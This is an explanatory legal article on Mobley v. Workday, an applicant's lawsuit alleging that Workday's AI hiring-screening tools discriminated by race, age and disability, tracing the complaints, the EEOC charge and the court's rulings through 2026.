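# Mobley v. Workday: Derek Mobley's 2023 complaint and Workday's denials

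## The parties, the software and the laws

On 21 February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, Inc., a software company based in Pleasanton, California, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleged that the tools Workday supplies to employers for screening job applicants discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability, and asked to represent other applicants in the same position. Workday denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

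Mobley sought money, a declaration that the practices were unlawful and an injunction against them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let him file another. On 20 February 2024 he filed the much fuller *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the source of most of the public detail about his career and how he believes the software works. It gives only his side, and no court has yet weighed it against evidence.

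### The applicant

Mobley is a Black man born in 1974 who, according to his pleadings, has anxiety and depression. He graduated cum laude in finance from Morehouse College in Atlanta in 1995. He also earned an associate degree in network systems administration with honours from ITT Technical Institute, according to TechTarget's *Lawsuit alleges Workday's AI enables hiring bias*, a press report on the original complaint.

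In the amended complaint, Mobley lists ten jobs he has held since college. Among other jobs, he was a credit analyst at a bank, a collections supervisor at Bank of America, a customer service representative at the Internal Revenue Service, a support specialist at AT&T Digital Life and an engineer at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. He also ran a mortgage company, dispatched insurance claims for Allstate and drove for Uber. He lists these jobs to show that he was qualified for the customer-service, IT-support and finance jobs he later sought.

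Two items on Mobley's résumé are proxies, meaning that they reveal protected traits without naming them. Morehouse is a historically Black college that admits only men, so a recruiter or a program can infer that an applicant who went there is very probably a Black man. A graduation year of 1995 suggests that the applicant is over 40. Depression does not show up on a résumé in this way, and Mobley's disability claim is instead based on the tests that some employers required him to take.

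### What Workday sells, and the path of an application

Workday sells human-resources software by subscription, mostly to medium-sized and large organisations. Mobley alleges that more than 10,000 organisations use it, including over half of the Fortune 500. By his figures, its recruiting product handled 2.2 million US job requisitions (employers' requests to fill a post) in May 2023, nearly 22 per cent of all openings in the country that month. He projected 266 million applications and 24 million job offers for 2023, or about eleven applications for each offer. Mobley alleges that automated tools screen all of this traffic, but these figures measure only its volume.

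The applications Mobley describes begin with an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn or Indeed. The link takes him to a page on the employer's website that runs on Workday's platform. There he creates a username and password, uploads his résumé or types in his details, and then waits for an email. He alleges that many of the jobs also required him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test as part of the application.

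Between the upload and the email, software may score or rank the application, which leaves it available to the recruiter, though a recruiter with 300 applicants may open only the top 30. Software may also reject the application before anyone has read it. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others. He quotes the company's website, where Workday advertised that it could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "disposition" to mean giving an application a final status, such as rejected.

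The court has since treated ranking as potentially serious too. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group suit that each member must choose to join. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the court identified a common policy in the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". According to Mealey's' *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, the ruling also left open the possibility that a ranking could count as a hiring recommendation. In July 2025 the court added applicants whom employers had scored, ranked or screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features Workday gained through a later acquisition.

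Employers write the job requirements and do the hiring. How much of the screening they leave to the software is a question of fact. It is hard for an applicant to answer, because a rejection email looks much the same whether a recruiter read the résumé or a filter discarded it.

### Four statutes and two kinds of discrimination

Mobley brought his federal claims under four statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Mobley's claim under it is based on race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. Mobley turned 40 in 2014, three years before the earliest application he describes. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids discrimination against a qualified person with a disability in application procedures and hiring. The US Equal Employment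 Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these three statutes.

The fourth is Section 1981, which comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Short accounts of the case tend to leave it out, as does *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Karasik, Maatman and Schaller's law firm note on the January 2024 ruling. Section 1981 gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. It covers race but not age or disability. It has a four-year time limit and requires no prior complaint to the EEOC. Mobley used it only to allege intentional discrimination.

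Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait, such as a hotel manager rejecting a qualified receptionist's application because she is Black. Judge Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out what a plaintiff must allege: that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, suffered an adverse decision, and either saw similar people outside the group treated better or can point to other circumstances that suggest discrimination. An employer's knowledge that a policy hurts one group is not enough to establish the intent this kind of claim requires.

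Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. For example, a bank might reject every applicant who left college more than ten years ago because it believes recent graduates learn its systems faster. If 70 of 100 applicants under 40 pass this screen but only 5 of 100 over 40 do, the rejected applicants would have to show that the disparity is significant, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. The bank could then try to justify its rule. Under Title VII and the ADA, a practice must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. The ADEA test is easier for employers to meet, since it requires only a reasonable factor other than age.

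Mobley alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact for race and age, but only disparate impact for disability. Because software has no motives, a disparate treatment claim must show intent by the people who built, sold or used it, while a disparate impact claim can start from the software's results.

The federal government has withdrawn its support for disparate impact since Mobley sued. In September 2025 the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending charges that rested solely on unintentional discrimination, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional and argued that only practices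 reflecting a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination should be unlawful. By October 2026 a proposal to withdraw the guidelines had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

That office advises the executive branch, and its opinions do not bind courts. Private individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, as Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* noted after the EEOC changed its policy. A separate dispute is whether the ADEA allows such claims from job applicants, as opposed to existing employees. Judge Lin has ruled that it does, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

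### Why suing a vendor is harder

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him, which are the usual defendants when an applicant alleges discrimination. Those employers all used Workday's platform, which on his theory connects more than a hundred rejections by otherwise unrelated employers.

Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA prohibit discrimination only by certain kinds of organizations and people. Workday describes itself as a software vendor, and it was not offering Mobley any of the jobs he applied for. If it falls outside every category these statutes cover, his claims under them fail, no matter how biased its tools may be.

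The simplest category is the employer, which Title VII and the ADA define as a business with at least 15 employees in 20 or more weeks of the year, and the ADEA sets the minimum at 20 employees. Workday has enough employees to qualify, but that does not make it the employer of people who apply for jobs with its customers.

An employment agency is a body that regularly procures workers for employers. It breaks the law if it refuses to refer someone for a job because of a protected trait. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which the EEOC filed though it was not a party to the case, gives contrasting examples. One court held that a law school was an employment agency because its placement office was the main channel through which employers hired its students. Another held that a newspaper was not, because it only printed job advertisements. A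 company that only screens people who have already applied falls between these examples, and whether it procures workers is disputed.

An agent is a third party to which an employer has delegated a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The category comes from the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In a 1982 case, a federal appeals court applied the idea to an outside administrator of retirement benefits whose mortality tables led to higher payments for men. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that if an employer sorts its applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

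An indirect employer controls and interferes with a person's access to a job without employing that person. The leading case, from 1973, concerned a male nurse whose patients hired him directly. A hospital blocked him from reaching female patients who wanted to employ him, and the court held that the hospital could be liable even though it would never have been his employer. The EEOC compared Workday, as Mobley portrays it, to that hospital, a gatekeeper between the applicant and the people who might hire him.

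The original complaint presented Workday as an employment agency. Mobley's lawyers raised the agent and indirect-employer theories only when they defended that complaint against dismissal. The amended complaint pleads all three. In July 2024 Judge Lin let the case proceed on the agent theory, rejected the employment-agency theory and did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

### The charge at the EEOC

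Before suing under Title VII or the ADA, an applicant must file a charge of discrimination with the EEOC and obtain a notice of the right to sue. The agency can generally take 180 days to issue the notice, according to the EEOC's *After You Have Filed a Charge*. An age claim also requires a charge but no notice, and the applicant may sue 60 days after filing the charge.

Mobley filed his charge with the EEOC's Oakland field office on 3 June 2021 and an amended charge on 19 July. The agency dismissed the charge and issued a notice of his right to sue on 22 November 2022. After receiving the notice, he had 90 days to sue.

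Mobley sued 91 days after the EEOC issued the notice. Even if he received it the day it was issued, he sued in time, because the ninetieth day was Presidents' Day and the federal rules move a deadline that falls on a public holiday to the next working day. Workday objected to the scope of his EEOC charge, accepting that it raised disparate impact but arguing that it did not raise intentional discrimination. Judge Lin rejected this argument in January 2024. As Karasik and colleagues recount, she held that courts must read such charges generously, and that any investigation of the tools' effects would have overlapped with one into deliberate bias.

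The dismissal does not necessarily mean that the EEOC found in Workday's favour. The agency's standard form, *Dismissal and Notice of Rights* (2020), lists several possible reasons for closing a file. Some are judgments against the charge, such as that it was filed too late or that the statutes do not cover the organisation accused. Another is that the EEOC will not investigate further and has not determined whether more work would uncover a violation. "This does not mean the claims have no merit", the form adds, and it also does not certify that the accused organisation has complied with the law.

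Mobley does not state in the amended complaint which reason the EEOC gave him. Whatever the reason, the notice allowed him to sue, and a court would decide the merits independently. In April 2024 the EEOC supported him in court, arguing that the amended complaint gave enough grounds to treat Workday as an entity covered by the anti-discrimination laws. It took no position on whether his allegations were true.

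## What Mobley says happened to his applications

Mobley's original complaint, filed in February 2023, contained almost nothing about individual applications. As Karasik and colleagues recount, he alleged only that he had applied to companies that used Workday and had received no offers. In the amended complaint a year later, he described twelve applications, giving the time of refusal to the minute for a few of them, and explained how he thinks the software came to discriminate.

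### The original complaint

Mobley alleged in 2023 that he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs since 2018 and that every employer had turned him down. The law firm blog Workforce Bulletin quotes his wording: "at least 80-100 positions that upon information and belief use Workday". "Upon information and belief" is legal wording, and here it means that Mobley believed these employers used Workday but did not know it first-hand.

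Mobley put part of the blame on Workday's customers. He alleged that the tools let them apply "discriminatory and subjective judgments" to applicants, according to a TechTarget article published the week of the filing. He also alleged that the tools allow "preselection" of people outside the protected groups, according to Law and the Workplace, a blog by the law firm Proskauer. Preselection means choosing candidates before the competition has properly begun. For example, an insurer's recruiter might mark the applicants under 40 for interviews before comparing résumés.

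In the same complaint he alleged that Workday's system "determines whether an employer should accept or reject an application", according to IT Pro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. This is hard to reconcile with the allegation that recruiters exercise subjective judgment, which would mean that people make the choice and the software only helps them. In the amended complaint, Mobley attributed the choice to the software. He defined the policy he was attacking as Workday's decision to use an automated system "in lieu of human judgment", and he dropped the word "preselection", though a reference to "subjective practices" remains.

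### From 80 to 100 jobs to more than 100

The more familiar figure, over 100 jobs since 2017, comes from the amended complaint. Its count starts a year earlier than the original complaint's, so it includes a September 2017 application to Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and it continues into January 2024. Mobley also stopped qualifying his claim about who used Workday. He now alleged that the employers "exclusively use" it for screening, and cited application addresses ending in myworkday.com.

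The later filing date does not fully explain the larger number. MLex's *Workday facing lawsuit alleging AI hiring tools perpetuate discrimination* (2023) had already reported, on the day Mobley filed the original complaint, that employers had passed him over for more than 100 jobs. That figure is consistent with "at least 80-100," and the reporter may have rounded up.

An unbroken run of refusals is striking, but its likelihood depends on the chance of an offer from each application. If each application independently had the one-in-eleven chance implied by Mobley's projection for 2023, about one applicant in 14,000 would get no offer from 100 applications. If his chance was nearer one in fifty, because the jobs were popular or his résumé suited them poorly, about 13 in 100 would get none. Mobley does not say in the amended complaint how many people competed for any of these jobs, or who got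 them.

A rejection also doesn't always mean that he failed the screening. Mobley (2025) wrote in *Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* that he "never received an interview for most of the jobs". Taken literally, this means that he got some interviews, and must have passed the screening in those cases before someone rejected him. The wording may just be imprecise, since he also wrote in that motion that Workday had rejected his applications every time.

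### The people he sought to represent

Mobley's original complaint proposed one broad class of people who had applied since 3 June 2019, were Black, over 40 or disabled, and had been kept by the screening from being "referred and/or permanently hired". The period starts exactly two years before he filed his EEOC charge, probably because Title VII limits back pay to the two years before a charge.

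The amended complaint keeps the date but divides the class into three:

- Black applicants who went through the screening process
- applicants over 40 who went through it
- applicants with a diagnosed mental health or cognitive condition who had to take a Workday-branded cognitive assessment or personality test

The disability group is much narrower than before. The amended complaint excludes a wheelchair user who applied in 2020 and took no test, who would have belonged to the original class. The race and age groups became wider in one respect, because Mobley no longer required applicants to have been unsuccessful. The new wording would include a 50-year-old whom the software recommended and the employer hired.

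After the 2024 complaint, Mobley brought a later one with additional plaintiffs. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that by March 2026 Workday was seeking to dismiss parts of it.

### Twelve refusals

Mobley offers these applications in the amended complaint as a sample of the hundred or more. The table gives the hour wherever he does.

| Employer | Job | Applied | Refused |
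|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Service Solutions Technical Consultant | September 2017 | 16 October 2017 |
| Equifax | Fraud Analyst | September 2018 | 1 October 2018 |
| Expedia | Corporate Travel Consultant | 23 September 2018 | 2 October 2018, 2:19 a.m. |
| Fiserv | Claim Support Representative | 31 March 2019 | 1 April 2019, 9:40 a.m. |
| NCR | Help Desk Support Technician | June 2019 | 20 June 2019 |
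| Duke Energy | Associate Customer Care Specialist | 31 August 2019 | No date given |
| Unum | Customer Service Representative | 31 August 2019 | "That same day", 12:52 a.m. |
| Quicken Loans | Purchase Specialist | 1 September 2019 | 3 September 2021 |
| Sedgwick | Service Center Representative | 25 March 2021 | 6 April 2021 |
| Comcast | Virtual Telesales Representative | 1 April 2021 | 12 April 2021 |
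| Unum | Customer Services Specialist | 29 January 2022, 12:55 a.m. | 29 January 2022, 1:50 a.m. |
| ResMed | Customer Support Representative | 9 January 2024 | 11 January 2024, 3:52 a.m. |

Mobley alleges that he met the experience and education requirements for every job in the table, but he does not say what those requirements were.

Mobley's application to Hewlett Packard Enterprise is his best example of being qualified for a job he didn't get. He was already working there as a contractor, and he alleges that the qualifications for the permanent job "mirrored" those of the post he held. But the rejection came at least sixteen days after he applied, and he does not give the hour, so it is weak evidence that software made the decision. The company may also have had a stronger candidate.

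The second Unum application is Mobley's best example of automation. He applied to the insurer for a remote customer-service job at 12:55 a.m. on a Saturday and received a rejection 55 minutes later. He gives less evidence here that he was qualified, citing only his general experience of such work and saying that he met the requirements.

Sedgwick took twelve days to refuse him, Comcast eleven and Expedia nine. These slower refusals do not rule out automated screening, because software can score an application at once and the employer can send the email later, but they left plenty of time for a person to read the résumé. Mobley applied to Hewlett Packard, Equifax, Expedia and Fiserv before 3 June 2019, when the proposed class period begins. He may also have applied to NCR before then, but he gives only the month.

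Two of the entries look like mistakes. Quicken Loans probably refused him on 3 September 2019, two days after he applied, rather than two years later. The 2019 Unum refusal is listed at 12:52 a.m. on the day he applied, which would mean he applied in the first 52 minutes of that day. This is possible, since he applied to Unum at about that hour in 2022, but the email may equally have come the following night or at 12:52 p.m. The timing matters a little because the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited this email among the night-time refusals when it let the case proceed.

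### What an email at 1:50 a.m. can show

The 2022 application to Unum was turned down within the hour, much more likely by software than by someone at Unum or a recruiter working for it in another time zone. The court later found automation a plausible inference from the night-time emails, but that doesn't establish what kind of software it was.

Mobley believes that a model trained on past hiring marked him down, but a much simpler mechanism would produce the same rejection email. Application forms often include knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has two years' call-centre experience or can work at weekends, and an employer can have the system reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. Such a rule is not derived from past hiring. It might still exclude more older applicants than younger ones, but the employer would have written it, so Workday would be harder to blame for the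 result.

Jill Hughes, a medical writer who joined the age claim, reported similar automated rejections at hours such as 2:40 a.m. on a Sunday. According to Mobley's motion, some of her emails read "You do not meet the minimum requirements for this role", although by her account she met every posted requirement. That wording could have come from a knock-out rule that misread her answers, or it could be a stock sentence attached to every refusal.

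The hour of an email can also mislead because a recruiter may reject an applicant at four in the afternoon and leave the system to send the message overnight. Such a delay cannot easily explain the 2022 Unum refusal, since the application had not arrived by the previous afternoon. It could explain Expedia's email, which came after nine days, and ResMed's, which came after a full working day. Fiserv's refusal is the most ordinary of those with a stated hour. Mobley applied on a Sunday and heard back at 9:40 on Monday morning, which is as consistent with a recruiter clearing the weekend's applications as with an automated rejection.

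### How he says the bias gets in

Mobley's explanation in the amended complaint begins with how machine-learning models are trained. The software derives its rules from past examples, such as old applications and their outcomes, instead of having people write them by hand. It finds the features that went with success and scores new applicants on them. If the people who made the earlier decisions were prejudiced, the model learns to repeat their prejudice. Mobley quotes a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst: "Biased training data lead to discriminatory models."

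He also alleges that Workday's tools keep learning from each customer. For example, if an insurer's recruiters kept passing over people with thirty years of experience, the tool would, on his account, learn the pattern and recommend fewer of them. The recruiters would then hire fewer, and the next batch of data would be even more skewed against them. This coherently explains how one employer's bias could grow stronger. It does not explain rejections from a hundred unrelated employers as well, unless most of them shared the same bias or the software applied what it learned from one customer to others. Mobley does not say which he means.

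This could happen even if the tools had no data on an applicant's race or age, because they can learn from proxies. Mobley lists postcode, college and membership of certain groups. If an employer had seldom hired from historically Black colleges, a model trained on its records could learn to give applicants from Morehouse lower scores without any entry for race. He also describes his long employment history as a possible proxy for age. His 1995 graduation date is a more obvious one, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as part of the résumé that the tools received. In the amended complaint, Mobley gives the year in his biography but mentions only the college and the jobs when he describes the résumé.

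His main example is a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned in 2017. He says Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, without including the applicants' sex. The algorithm learned to favour wording that men used more often, and to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named an all-women's college. The Morehouse case is closely parallel, because there too the college's name reveals a trait that the employer had left out of the data.

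The Amazon example makes the mechanism he alleges believable, but it involves another company's tool and discrimination by sex rather than race, age or disability. According to IT Pro, Amazon used the tool only in simulated tests. Mobley contradicts himself about the applicants, writing in one paragraph that most were white men and in the next that all were. He also cites a 2019 study of hospital software that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because Black patients had less money to spend on care, the software rated them healthier than equally sick white patients.

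Mobley's explanation also involves pymetrics, whose assessments draw on neuroscience and AI and connect to Workday's platform. He believes the pymetrics algorithms learn only from an employer's existing staff. If so, applicants score well by resembling the people who already work there, and a company with few Black or older employees will tend to stay that way. He makes the same complaint about referrals, since employees tend to recommend people like themselves, which would be true even without AI. He does not identify any application in which he took a pymetrics assessment. In his 2024 brief against dismissal, he extended the claim to Workday's own tools, which he described as "only trained to replicate the incumbent workforce", according to Lexis Legal News.

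For his disability claim, Mobley alleges that the Workday-branded assessments and personality tests detect traits associated with anxiety, depression and cognitive impairments. He says people with such conditions tend to do worse on the tests and that the software then screens them out. He calls the tests unlawful medical inquiries with no bearing on whether he would do the job well. Of the twelve sample applications, he mentions a test only for the one to Duke Energy. He received no feedback on that test, so he cannot show that a low score was the reason he did not get the job. He also does not quote any of the questions.

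Mobley also says Workday intentionally failed to build in safeguards against discrimination. He quotes a sociologist who said only 2.4 per cent of Workday's workforce was Black, and he argues that teams with little diversity produce biased models. This is weak evidence of how a particular model treats applicants, though it may be a fair criticism of the company's hiring.

### What he saw and what he believes

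Mobley knows first-hand what happened on the applicant's side, including which jobs he applied for and which tests he took. He can produce the emails, with their dates and times, and can also quote Workday's advertising.

Mobley pleads most of his allegations about how the software works "upon information and belief". These include his claims that the tools copy employers' preferences and that the pymetrics algorithms learn only from existing staff, and his allegations about the lack of safeguards and the purpose of the personality tests. They also include the allegation on which the whole suit depends, that the tools exclude Black, older and disabled applicants more often than others. He gives no pass rates for any of these groups.

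Mobley sometimes states an inference as fact. After describing the 55-minute refusal, he writes, "Clearly, Mobley's applications are being processed by Workday's algorithmic decision-making tools." Software was probably involved in that one application, but he can't tell from the email whether it was Workday's AI or a rule that Unum had set. The records that would settle the question belong to Workday and its customers.

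## How the court tested the claims

Workday has asked the court to dismiss all or part of each of the four versions of the complaint so far. Judge Rita Lin's rulings on those motions, in January and July 2024 and in March and June 2026, determine which claims remain.

A defendant who moves to dismiss a claim argues that the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. Judge Lin therefore had to accept Mobley's factual allegations and decide whether they made his claims plausible. Plausibility requires "more than a sheer possibility" that Workday broke the law, but Mobley did not have to show that it probably had. In its brief supporting Mobley, the EEOC cited a Supreme Court ruling that a judge should let a well-pleaded case continue even when its facts look hard to prove.

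### Can Workday be sued?

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Mobley argued in his original complaint that Workday's power over access to jobs made it an employment agency. Workday replied that it only supplied software that helped its customers screen applicants.

Judge Lin agreed with Workday on 19 January 2024. Mobley had neither described how he applied nor alleged that Workday helped to recruit and select anyone. He had also not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). This omission mattered because an insurer still makes the choice if a program enforces its rule about two years' experience, but not if the program works out for itself who looks like a good hire.

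She allowed him to amend his complaint, and much of her opinion advised him how, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024). To plead that Workday was an indirect employer, he needed facts showing that it controlled, took part in or interfered with the application process. For the agent theory, he needed facts showing that companies had delegated control over hiring to it. She also noted that he had not said what jobs he sought, what qualified him for them, or whether he did better when applying for similar jobs at employers that did not use Workday. Mobley added the jobs and his qualifications in February. The comparison between employers would have been the most telling, since the applicant would be the same in both cases, but her later ruling does not use such a comparison.

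The EEOC backed all three theories in a brief in April 2024. Its lawyers argued that screening and referring applicants is the traditional work of an employment agency, that Workday allegedly had significant control over access to jobs with its customers, and that those customers had allegedly let it make at least some hiring decisions. They did not vouch for the allegations, including Mobley's account of who made and owned the tools. Workday opposed the filing, but Judge Lin accepted both the brief and Workday's response because the case raised "issues of first impression", meaning questions courts had not yet settled.

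On 12 July 2024, the judge rejected the employment-agency theory, which the EEOC had supported. She held that to "procure" workers means to find them, which doesn't include screening people who have already applied. Mobley found the advertisements himself and had no contact with Workday until he had decided to apply. He alleged that Workday's systems "source candidates" but gave no supporting facts. She dismissed the theory permanently because he had already had a second chance to plead it.

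The agent theory succeeded. In its written motion, Workday had argued only that Mobley lacked the facts to support it. At the hearing in May, its lawyers also argued that the statutes make employers liable for their agents but do not allow suits against the agents themselves. They relied on a 1993 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA.

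In a July 2024 order, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late and would have lost on it anyway. The Ninth Circuit had two reasons for not holding supervisors personally liable. Congress exempted small employers, so it could hardly have meant to make individual workers liable, and an employer that faces liability will control its own supervisors. Judge Lin found that neither reason applies to Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and, on Mobley's account, its customers do not tightly control its tools.

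At the hearing, Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers do not know. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Judge Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable for a deliberate act. She held that Congress had closed this gap by including "any agent" in the definition of an employer.

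The judge saw no relevant difference between rejection by software and rejection by a person. The older cases depended on which task the employer had delegated, and she wrote that a rule covering human screeners but not automated ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Not every vendor is an agent, however. The maker of the spreadsheet in her example and the email provider that delivers the rejections are not agents, because their products take no part in choosing applicants. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

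The ruling therefore rests on a description of the software that Workday disputes. If the evidence showed that Unum's knock-out question caused the rejection 55 minutes after Mobley applied, Workday's role in that application would look much more like the spreadsheet maker's. Judge Lin did not decide whether Workday was also an indirect employer, because one theory of liability was enough for the federal claims to proceed.

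### Disparate impact

At this stage, Mobley only had to allege facts that made each element of disparate impact plausible: a specific practice, a significant disparity between groups, and a causal link between the practice and the disparity.

Mobley named the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as the discriminatory practice. Workday objected that there was no single practice because the tools vary by customer. It quoted his own complaint, which said that the tool "caters to the prejudicial preferences of the client-employer" and that only some employers required the tests. Judge Lin accepted that the tools vary but found it plausible, because so many employers in different industries had rejected him, that they share a discriminatory component, which Mobley still has to identify. In May 2025, when she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, she again treated the system's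 effect on older applicants as a question that common evidence could answer, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations, Bloomberg Law reported.

On disparity, Mobley could not say who had been hired in his place. Workday's side could point to an earlier case in which a man asked a court to infer a disparity at Uber from his own termination, and lost because it was a single data point. Judge Lin distinguished that case because Mobley had been rejected many times. She compared his record to that of a hundred qualified applicants with his traits who were all rejected by one employer. She thought his position was "even more compelling" because he had been rejected by many employers that used Workday, including one where he was already doing the job as a contractor.

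The comparison is generous to Mobley. If a hundred people with different résumés are all rejected, a trait they share is a likely explanation. One man who applies a hundred times brings the same strengths and weaknesses to every employer, so a badly presented résumé could explain all the rejections. The number of rejections had also not grown much since January, when Judge Lin found his personal experience insufficient. He had added detail about the jobs, his qualifications and the emails, along with research on biased models.

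On causation, the judge relied on the number of rejections, the emails sent in the early hours, the allegations of biased training data, and the academic work and Amazon example that Mobley cited. She found that together these made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, "such as a protected trait". The timing of the emails supports only the claim that software made the decision, so the allegations about training data have to connect that decision to race, age or disability.

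### An illustration: how unlikely are 100 refusals?

The pass rates in this illustration are invented. Suppose each application had a 5 per cent chance of passing the screen, independently of the others. The chance of 100 straight refusals would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the chance of passing were 2 per cent, it would be about 13 per cent. Even at the 5 per cent rate, if 10,000 people each made 100 applications, about 59 of them would fail every time.

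Real applications are not independent, and this makes long runs of failure more common. Suppose half of all applicants have a 9 per cent chance of success each time and the other half have a 1 per cent chance, because their résumés suit the jobs less well. The average is still 5 per cent, but about 18 per cent of applicants would now fail all 100 times, nearly all of them from the weaker half.

Proof of disparate impact requires a comparison between groups, and none of these figures provides one. Mobley's own record could look the same if Black and white applicants both passed 2 per cent of the time, which would mean no racial disparity, or if Black applicants passed 2 per cent of the time and white applicants 6 per cent, which would mean a large one. Telling these cases apart would require results for many similarly qualified applicants from each group.

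### Can job applicants bring the age claim?

Workday's lawyers also argued at the May 2024 hearing that the ADEA allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by applicants. The relevant clause forbids an employer to classify its employees in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities or otherwise harm "his status as an employee". The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the clause does not protect applicants. The opposing reading relies on the words "any individual". Judge Lin again found that Workday had raised the point too late, and added in a footnote that she would side with the applicants, following a 2017 decision of her district court.

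Workday made its full argument in January 2026. It said Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, which suggested that the law did not already cover them. It also argued that the 2017 decision no longer stood, because in 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The philanthropic arm of AARP, which advocates for older Americans, supported the applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

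Judge Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she noted that the Supreme Court had refused to draw this kind of conclusion from failed amendments, and that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference to the EEOC. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view. Bussing, an employment lawyer, thought Workday's arguments were weak and guessed that its strategy was to "fight everything and delay as much as possible". That criticism seems too harsh on this point, because two appeals courts have accepted Workday's conclusion.

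Workday then sought permission to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case finished. The plaintiffs had meanwhile filed a new complaint, but Workday maintained that an appeal was still needed, according to Mealey's *Workday* (2026). Judge Lin refused permission in July. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported her holding that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" because the parties were still gathering evidence and she had already provisionally approved the collective.

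Workday can raise the issue again on appeal after a final judgment. The age claim now alleges only disparate impact, and the whole collective depends on that claim. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with the other two courts, the federal age claim would fail whatever the evidence showed about the software.

### Intent

Mobley got further on disparate treatment than the result suggests, because Judge Lin rejected two of Workday's arguments. Workday argued that he had not shown he was qualified, but she pointed to his degrees and to past jobs similar to the ones he sought. Workday also argued that he had never disclosed his race or age. She found it plausible that the tools could detect both from his Morehouse degree, his 1995 graduation and his long work history.

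Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination failed. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the Ninth Circuit had held weeks earlier, in the Uber case, that awareness of a harmful effect is not enough to show intent. Mobley offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to have those effects. The vendor in Judge Lin's hypothetical, by contrast, would have been liable because it built the exclusion on purpose.

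The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims under Title VII, the ADEA and Section 1981, which left Mobley with no Section 1981 claim. He may ask to restore them if evidence exchanged before trial shows signs of intent. Workday's own bias tests would be an obvious place to look, but a federal judge ruled in mid-2026 that attorney-client privilege protects that data, according to Law360.

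### The California claims

In the 2024 complaint, Mobley added a claim under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to aid or abet job discrimination. He had to allege that an employer discriminated against him, that Workday knew the employer was breaking the law, and that Workday substantially helped the employer. But he accused only Workday of discrimination, not Unum, Comcast or any other employer, so he had not alleged a violation by an employer that Workday could have aided.

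Judge Lin gave Mobley 21 days to fix this claim by naming the employers, describing what each did and explaining how Workday knew. He let the deadline pass. Repairing the claim would have been awkward because it required culpable employers, and his main theory is that the employers had left the decisions to Workday's software.

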